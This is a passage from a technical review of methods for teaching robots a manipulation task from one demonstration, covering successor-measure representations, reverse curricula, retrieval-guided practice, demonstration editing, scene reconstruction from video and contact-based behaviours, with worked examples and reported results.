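Forward-backward representations sound like another combination of forward and backward simulation, but their backward part doesn't predict the past. They summarise how often a policy will visit each state in the long run. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) defines this quantity, the successor measure, as

$$M^\pi(s,a,s') = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_{t+1} = s' \mid s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a,\, \pi).$$

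With $\gamma = 0.9$, if an arm reaches the shelf on its third step and stays there, $M$ for that state is 8.1. If it arrives on the fifth step, $M$ is 6.6. The expected return is the sum, over all states, of $M$ times the state's reward.

The method approximates this large table of visits with two neural networks that output short lists of numbers:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s').$$

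Here $\rho(s')$ is how often state $s'$ occurs in the training data, and $z$ is a list of numbers that identifies a task. The forward network $F$ describes where the policy for task $z$ will go, and the backward network $B$ describes a state as a place to arrive. For a reward $r$, the expected return is then $F(s,a,z)^\top z$ with

$$z = \sum_{s'} \rho(s')\,r(s')\,B(s').$$

The policy picks the action with the highest expected return. After training, a new task therefore requires only a new $z$.

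*Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) credits Pirotta and colleagues with using a single demonstration as the task description. If the reward for each state is how often the expert visits it relative to how often it appears in the training data, $r = \rho_E/\rho$, then $\rho$ cancels and $z$ becomes the average of $B$ over the demonstrated states. The program can calculate this average immediately, and the demonstration doesn't need to include actions.

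The average ignores the order of the states. If the state contains only positions, a recording of a cup going from the table to the shelf and the same recording played backwards give the same $z$. A learner could preserve the order by using the demonstrated states as successive goals, because the trained agent also accepts a goal state as a task. Because $z$ is a short list of numbers, it also represents the reward only approximately, so a policy may go to roughly the right place without the precision a grasp requires.

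One demonstration is enough only because the agent has already learned from a large body of other data. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) uses recordings from ExoRL, a public dataset, of an exploration algorithm seeking out unfamiliar states. Such data need no rewards or task labels, but they have to show the behaviour that the new task requires. If the exploring robot never lifted a cup, averaging $B$ over a demonstration of lifting won't supply the skill. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models* notes that the original method had worked only on toy problems and fairly simple movement tasks. On some benchmarks, its improved version matched standard agents trained on a single task with full access to the reward.

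*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a simpler way to train these agents, by predicting how a compressed description of the state changes, and leaves physical robots for future work. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) studies imitation when the dynamics differ from those in the training data. Training one agent in that study for a million steps took about 14 hours on one graphics processor. The agent can reuse that training for many demonstrations, but a heavier cup or a different gripper changes how often each action leads to each state, so the old $F$ may no longer be accurate.

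## Turning one successful run into a policy by practice and editing

A learner that can attempt the task and tell whether it succeeded needs less information from the recording. It can start its attempts from recorded states, consult the recording while it practises, or move parts of the recorded motion to fit a new scene and keep the versions that work. RIDM, described earlier, used a task reward only to tune how closely a robot followed a recording, but most of the methods below aim for a policy that also works from starting states and object positions the expert never showed.

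### Starting near the end

Reinforcement learning is slow when the only reward comes at the goal, because a learner that never gets there has nothing to learn from. Suppose a task takes 20 decisions, each with one right and one wrong option, and a single mistake makes the attempt fail. A learner that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it starts just before the last decision of a recorded successful run, it succeeds half the time and soon learns that decision. Once it succeeds 90% of the time from there, it can start one decision earlier. If it guesses the new decision and then uses what it has learned, it succeeds in $0.5 \times 0.9 = 45\%$ of attempts. Repeating this process, the learner needs about 2.2 attempts on average for its first success from each new start, or about 44 for all 20 starts. Practising until every start is reliable takes longer, but even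 100 attempts per start would total only 2,000.

A reverse curriculum starts the learner near the end of a demonstration and moves the starting point back as it improves. In 2018, Tim Salimans and Richard Chen used one with a single human demonstration to train a program to play Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. Reverse-forward curriculum learning (RFCL), which Tao and colleagues published in 2024, adds a second stage. Once the learner can complete the task from the beginning of a demonstration, it practises from other starting states, most often those where it has most to learn.

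*DISCODEMO* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapted RFCL to run thousands of simulations in parallel. RFCL assigned one simulation to each demonstration and moved the start back by 4 steps after three successes in a row. *DISCODEMO* assigns a group of simulations to each demonstration and moves the start back by 16 steps, or 0.8 seconds, once nine of the last ten attempts from the current start have succeeded. On a task of putting a banana in a bowl, with five demonstrations, this cut the reverse stage from 8.2 hours to 29 minutes, although it used more simulated steps. Running the original rule on 2,048 simulations did not help, because every simulation in a group then has to succeed three times in a row. With 400 simulations in a group, a policy that succeeds 99% of the time would pass that test about six times in a million.

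Moving the start back further each time reduces the number of stages but leaves the learner more to discover in each. In the example with 20 decisions, a learner moved back 16 at once would have to guess all 16, and would succeed about once in 73,000 attempts. Guessing is usually easier in robot tasks, because slightly different commands have similar effects. Park and colleagues also take half of every training batch from the demonstrations, so their learner doesn't have to discover everything by chance.

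Starting from a chosen state requires restoring everything in the scene, including speeds, grip and contacts. A simulator can restart from a saved state, but on a physical robot somebody would have to hold the cup in mid-air and close the gripper round it before each attempt. Ordinary logs also seldom contain the complete state. Park and colleagues recorded demonstrations on a real arm, estimated the objects' positions from a depth camera, and replayed the joint movements in a simulator, starting from the same layout. They took the complete states from the replays that succeeded. This method requires models of the objects and a record of the arm's movements.

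The method can handle some incomplete runs if the learner has its own test of success. If the log stops with the cup 10 centimetres short of the shelf, the learner starts from the last recorded state and has to find only the final movement, which is much easier than learning the whole task. If the log begins with the cup already in the gripper, the learner can first learn everything after the grasp, then practise from an empty gripper and use the recorded part as an intermediate goal. A gap in the middle of the log makes one stage of practice longer than the rest.

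### Consulting the run throughout practice

ReGIL, the one-demonstration method of Zhang and colleagues, needs no simulator and practises from ordinary starts. At every step, it compares the current camera image with the frames of the recording, using features from DINOv3, a pretrained vision network, and finds the five most similar frames. It then searches the recording, up to the latest of those frames, for the stretch that best matches the last five camera images, allowing for differences in speed.

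Using several images helps when the same scene occurs twice. Suppose the recording shows the gripper at heights of 0, 5, 10 and 5 centimetres, and the robot's gripper is now at 5. That height matches two frames, one on the way up and one on the way down. If the gripper was at 0 a moment ago, the pair (0, 5) matches the first two frames, and the recorded action is to continue upwards. If it was at 10, the pair (10, 5) matches the last two.

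During the first part of training, the robot simply executes the action recorded at the matching point. The program stores the attempts that succeed alongside the demonstration. The learned policy then takes over and improves by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r_{t+1} = -\frac{1}{H+1}\, d\big(\text{last } H+1 \text{ images},\ \text{matched stretch}\big),$$

where $d$ is the total mismatch and $H = 4$. A cloning term keeps the policy close to the stored successes, with a weight that gradually falls to zero.

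An exact replay of the demonstration earns the highest possible reward, zero, at every step. A robot that waits in a demonstrated position also earns zero, because all five of its images match the same frame. The reward therefore keeps the robot near the demonstrated path but does not necessarily move it along that path. The early guidance and the cloning term presumably push it towards the goal.

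With at most 500,000 training steps on LIBERO and 300,000 on Meta-World, another set of simulated tasks, ReGIL learned faster and ended with higher success rates than its baselines on most tasks. The main exception was hammering, where guided practice produced only 456 steps of successful behaviour on average, compared with 1,716 to 3,223 on the other Meta-World tasks. Without guided practice, the learner failed on the LIBERO tasks that Zhang and colleagues tested.

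Success also depended heavily on the pretrained vision network. In a comparison of retrieval settings on LIBERO, the average success rate was 47% with DINOv3, 17% with R3M and 2% with CLIP.

On the real robot, the tasks were to reach a target, insert a plug into a cup and open a box. The table shows average success rates over the three tasks, each based on 60 trials.

| Method | Target as demonstrated | Target moved |
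|---|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstration | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| Practice without retrieval | 61.7% | 45.0% |
| Cloning the demonstration and stored successes | 96.7% | 68.3% |
| ReGIL | 96.7% | 80.0% |

The robot practised for 8,000 to 10,000 steps per task, which took between 40 minutes and an hour, including manual resets. Most of the improvement over cloning came from the successes collected by following the matched actions. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate by another 12 percentage points when the targets were moved, but with 60 trials this could be chance ($p = 0.144$). The targets also did not move far; the cup, for example, stayed within 4.5 centimetres of its original place.

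Following the matched actions already worked most of the time. After the first 1,000 steps of practice on the reaching task, the store of successes held 814 steps, including the demonstration. This makes ReGIL a good way to extend a demonstration that nearly works when replayed from new starting points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that guided replay may rarely succeed in more complex settings, which would leave little to store beyond the demonstration.

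### Moving the recording with the object

A learner that knows where the objects are can adapt a recorded demonstration before it acts. MimicGen, a 2023 system, cuts a demonstration into segments and ties each one to an object. In a new scene, it adjusts each segment to fit where that object is now. It runs the result in a simulator and keeps the successful runs as training data.

Suppose a cup stands on a table at (40, 0), in centimetres, with its handle pointing right. The recorded gripper approaches from the right and closes on the handle at (44, 0). In the new scene, the cup stands at (30, 20) and has turned 90 degrees anticlockwise. If $c$ is the old position of the cup, $c'$ the new one and $R$ the rotation, a recorded gripper position $p$ becomes

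$$p' = c' + R\,(p - c).$$

A turn of 90 degrees anticlockwise changes $(x, y)$ into $(-y, x)$, which gives the following positions.

| Moment | Recorded gripper | Relative to the cup | After the turn | New gripper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | (50, 5) | (10, 5) | (−5, 10) | (25, 30) |
| Line up | (50, 0) | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (30, 30) |
| Grasp | (44, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (30, 24) |

The gripper also turns by 90 degrees, so it arrives from the side where the handle now is. The next segment, carrying the cup and setting it down, is defined relative to the shelf. If the shelf has not moved, this segment stays as recorded, and the program adds a short movement to join the two segments. The cup ends up in the right place because the gripper holds it exactly as it did in the demonstration.

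This calculation requires the position and orientation of every relevant object, and the demonstration must be cut in the right place. If the first segment ends just before the gripper closes, the program applies the shelf's transformation to the grasp, and the gripper closes at (44, 0), where there is no longer a cup. Even with a good cut, the new path may be out of the arm's reach. Several demonstrations would help, because the program could choose the one whose layout is closest to the new scene.

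### Learning where to cut and how to adjust

*ONEDEMO* (Qian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose the cuts and corrections. A language model takes a task description and a summary of the recording, then lists the stages and the object each belongs to. At the start of each stage, the policy decides how many recorded steps to use and how to adjust them. The reward depends only on whether the task succeeds. For the cup, the policy would make about two such decisions per attempt instead of choosing hundreds of motor commands.

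OneDemo first shifts each segment with its object but does not rotate it. In the example, this puts the grasp at (34, 20), to the right of the cup, where the handle would be if the cup had not turned. The policy can learn to correct this with a 90-degree turn about the cup's centre, which moves the grasp to (30, 24). The general formula for the gripper's pose is

$$\tilde T_t = A\,\Delta T\,A^{-1}\,B\,T_t,$$

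where $T_t$ is the recorded pose, $B$ the shift, $A$ the object's present pose and $\Delta T$ the learned correction. Qian and colleagues start with the shift alone because rotating the path may be unnecessary for a round object and can take the arm into an awkward or impossible position.

On 15 Meta-World tasks, where the corrections could only shift the path, OneDemo's average success rate was 67.3% before training, 89.7% with learned timing and 92.7% with learned corrections as well. It reached its best result after an average of 53,700 simulated steps. The large gain from timing may partly reflect a weak baseline, because the untrained version chose its cuts with a randomly initialised network. A sensible cut by hand might have done much better than 67.3%.

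Corrections mattered more for threading a needle-like part with two arms, where success was 32.1% with learned timing alone and 81.8% with learned timing and corrections. The method did less well on tasks that need continual adjustment, succeeding in 75.2% of trials on Soccer and 56.8% on Stick Pull, because the robot follows each segment without reacting to anything that happens during it.

Qian and colleagues also used OneDemo to generate training data for nine two-armed tasks. From one demonstration per task, it produced a successful run in 98.4% of new layouts on average. A recurrent network trained to imitate 1,000 of these runs succeeded in 99.6% of trials. The published success rate for the same kind of network trained on 1,000 runs from DexMimicGen, a two-armed version of MimicGen, is 76.3%.

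These figures depended heavily on the simulator. Training OneDemo took up to 204,800 simulated attempts per task, each with exact object positions and an automatic test of success. For tasks where the correct destination varies, the language model's instructions also included examples of the different cases, so some information came from outside the single run. The method also cannot produce a different way of doing the task. In another benchmark, where the better arm depended on the layout, Qian and colleagues used one demonstration for each arm on two of the four tasks.

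### Rebuilding the scene from a video

Heppert, Nguyen and Valada (2026), in *Scaling Single Human Demonstrations for Imitation Learning using Generative Foundational Models*, build a simulator from a single video of a person, recorded with depth measurements. Their method, Real2Gen, has four steps:

1. Find the objects that the person uses, and record how the main one moves.
2. Generate three-dimensional models of them with Point-E, a pretrained generative model, and scale these models to match the video.
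3. Put the models in a simulator at random positions, have a scripted robot perform the task, and keep the successful runs.
4. Train a policy on those runs.

With 800 runs and five models of each object, Real2Gen's policy succeeded in 37.5% of simulated trials with unfamiliar objects, averaged over three tasks. DITTO, which transfers the demonstrated object motion directly to the new scene, succeeded in 10.9%. But DITTO was designed to work with the same object used in the demonstration, so the comparison favours Real2Gen.

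The demonstrated path contributed less than the figures suggest. When putting a sponge or a can on a tray, the scripted robot does not use this path and places the object in the middle of the tray. In these two tasks, the video mainly supplies the identity, appearance and size of the objects. The scripted robot uses the recorded motion only when standing a paper roll upright, a task in which the policy succeeded in 25.0% of simulated trials. People also checked the generated models and found that, of 100 attempts, 61 produced a usable sponge and 18 a usable tray.

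On a real robot, the policy put the sponge on the tray in 64% of 14 trials with easy layouts and 30% of 20 trials with hard ones. It succeeded in 21% of trials with the can and 24% with the paper roll. Heppert and colleagues had found that their matching typically made objects 18% too large, so they shrank the models before training these policies. The most common failure was missing the sponge by a few centimetres, because the depth camera is inaccurate at close range.

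### Finding other ways to succeed

Editing a demonstration preserves the expert's habits. When Park and colleagues trained policies on data from their own version of MimicGen, the robot sometimes took a roundabout route past the banana before grasping it. Practice can remove such detours, since a learner that only has to reach the goal can find a shorter route. But once it has found one reliable solution, training gives it little incentive to find others. Its runs then cover only a narrow band of states, so a policy cloned from them is more prone to compounding errors.

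DiscoDemo, the method of Park and colleagues, therefore combines the reverse curriculum with a reward for variety. For each attempt, it draws a random list of three numbers, $z$, and adds the reward

$$r_{\text{div}} = \big(\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big)^{\top} z,$$

where $\phi$ is a learned description of the state. Different values of $z$ thus reward movement in different directions, but only in attempts that complete the task.

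Discounting makes this reward encourage different routes to the same goal. Without discounting, a detour out and back would earn nothing, because the rewards for the two movements cancel. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving one unit in the rewarded direction immediately and moving back 100 steps later gives a total discounted reward of $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$.

Park and colleagues used 20 demonstrations for each of four tasks to generate 3,000 successful runs per task with DiscoDemo and with several other methods. They then trained the same pretrained robot policy on each set. Policies trained on DiscoDemo's data succeeded in 62% of simulated trials and 78% of real-robot trials, compared with 40% and 39% for the strongest alternative in each setting. The real-robot figures come from one training run per method, with 20 trials per task, but the difference is too large to attribute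 to chance in those trials.

The runs became more varied as the weight on the extra reward increased, but the average success of the resulting policies peaked at an intermediate weight. Qian and colleagues found that OneDemo's data varied less than DexMimicGen's when they measured each motion relative to its object, and they suggest that this consistency made the data easier to clone.

Both findings can be true if a policy needs examples from across the states it will meet, without contradictory actions in similar states. Park and colleagues found that success was more closely associated with variety across all 3,000 runs, which included different object positions, than with the number of ways to solve one layout. OneDemo's data also covered the full range of layouts. But the two studies used different tasks and policies, and only DiscoDemo's policies had to work on a real robot. Small errors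 in the simulation may make extra variety more valuable in that case.

### Following contacts instead of positions

Moving a segment with its object works only if the object keeps its shape. If a new door handle has to turn 60 degrees instead of 45, even a perfectly transferred motion stops 15 degrees short. In *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Li and Brock (2026) instead record which contacts guide each movement. They represent a task as a sequence of behaviours of four types: moving freely, sliding over a surface, moving along a line and turning about an axis. Most behaviours in contact end when a contact appears or disappears, so the robot turns the handle as far as it needs to for the door to open.

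A single recording often doesn't show which type applies. A part that moves in a straight line may be in a groove, or somebody may have slid it straight across a flat surface. The robot therefore replays the demonstration and pushes sideways halfway through the movement. The part is on a surface if it moves sideways, and in a groove if something blocks it. The push provides information missing from the expert's demonstration, as the one departure from the expert's rule did in the pole example.

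Li and Brock demonstrated an insertion puzzle once and tested the robot on that puzzle and two others with different internal shapes. Their method completed each puzzle in 10 of 10 trials. A method that transfers the recorded path completed the demonstrated puzzle in 9 trials but never completed the other two. Four methods that learned from 30 demonstrations never completed any of the three. The test suits Li and Brock's method well because all three puzzles require the same sequence of contacts.

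The robot needed further help when that sequence changed. After one demonstration with a door lock, it succeeded in all 20 trials on that lock but in none on a second, taller lock. A person then guided the key towards the new keyhole, and the robot succeeded in 15 of 20 trials. A second correction, showing how to wiggle the key, raised that to all 20. The robot also opened four different latches in 39 of 40 trials, but people demonstrated a separate grasp for each new latch.

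The method used neither a simulator nor a learned reward. Its designers supplied much of the knowledge it used by choosing the four behaviours and setting force and distance thresholds for different objects. In the experiments, the researchers assumed that the program had cut the demonstration in the right places, and they put textured stickers on objects to help the robot recognise them. The method suits mechanisms that guide the hand, such as locks and drawers. Li and Brock say that it would fail at drawing, where the exact path is the goal, and at handling soft materials.

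### Searching around the run

A robot can also delay exploration until the recorded motion stops working. Xu, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodic Imitation for Adaptive Exploration around Demonstrations*, compare the robot's progress with a clock that follows the demonstration. If the allowed delay is 10 steps, and the clock is at step 40 but the robot is closest to the state at step 25, the program stops the clock and begins to search.

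It does this by scattering target points around the demonstrated path. The points stay close to the path while the robot is making progress and spread out, mainly sideways, when it gets stuck. The controller plans a path of $T$ states $x_t$ to cover the $N$ points $q_i$ by minimising

$$\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{t,t'} k(x_t,x_{t'}) - \frac{2}{TN}\sum_{t,i} k(x_t,q_i),$$

where $k$ is larger for states that are closer together. The first term penalises staying in one area, and the second rewards visiting the target points. The program includes the robot's last ten plans in the calculation, so it tends to search new places. This is ergodic control, which makes the time spent in each region match a chosen distribution.

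Xu and colleagues tested the method in a two-dimensional maze, moving the gaps in the walls by 50 different offsets after recording the demonstration. The robot could find a displaced gap by searching along the wall and then return to the demonstrated path. Xu and colleagues state that methods based on retrieval or generative models would never succeed here, but they report no comparison with those methods. ReGIL, for example, continues to learn from practice, so it might also find the gap after enough attempts.

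The search needs no reward or retraining, but it needs enough time and a safe place to explore. Bumping into a wall in the maze only delayed the robot, but a robot searching sideways with a full cup could spill it before finding a way round.

### What each result needed besides the run

| Method | Demonstrations per task | Practice | Feedback | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGIL, real robot | 1 | 8,000–10,000 steps | Success signal and similarity to the run | Pretrained vision |
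| OneDemo, Meta-World | 1 | 53,700 simulated steps on average | Success signal | Object positions, stages named by a language model |
| Real2Gen | 1 video | 800 successful simulated runs | Final position of the object | Pretrained vision and 3D models, scripted robot |
| DiscoDemo | 20 | 50 million simulated steps | Success signal and variety | Resets, exact states, pretrained robot policy |
| Li and Brock | 1, plus corrections | Probing on the real robot | Contact changes | Hand-designed behaviours, correct cuts |
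| Xu and colleagues | At least 1 | Search during the task | Progress along the run | Position of the robot |

The amounts of practice in the table differ greatly. At 20 steps per second, DiscoDemo's 50 million steps per task would take 29 days of continuous robot time, which is practical only in a simulator.

For simple tasks, the other requirements can make the demonstrated motion almost unnecessary. As one alternative, Park and colleagues tested a script that used exact object positions to produce 3,000 successful runs per task without any demonstration, though the resulting policies did relatively poorly. Real2Gen's script likewise needs no demonstrated path to put a sponge on a tray. The demonstrated run matters more in ReGIL, which takes its early actions and much of its reward from that run. It also matters more in Li and Brock's puzzles, where it shows the order of contacts that someone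 would otherwise have to script by hand.
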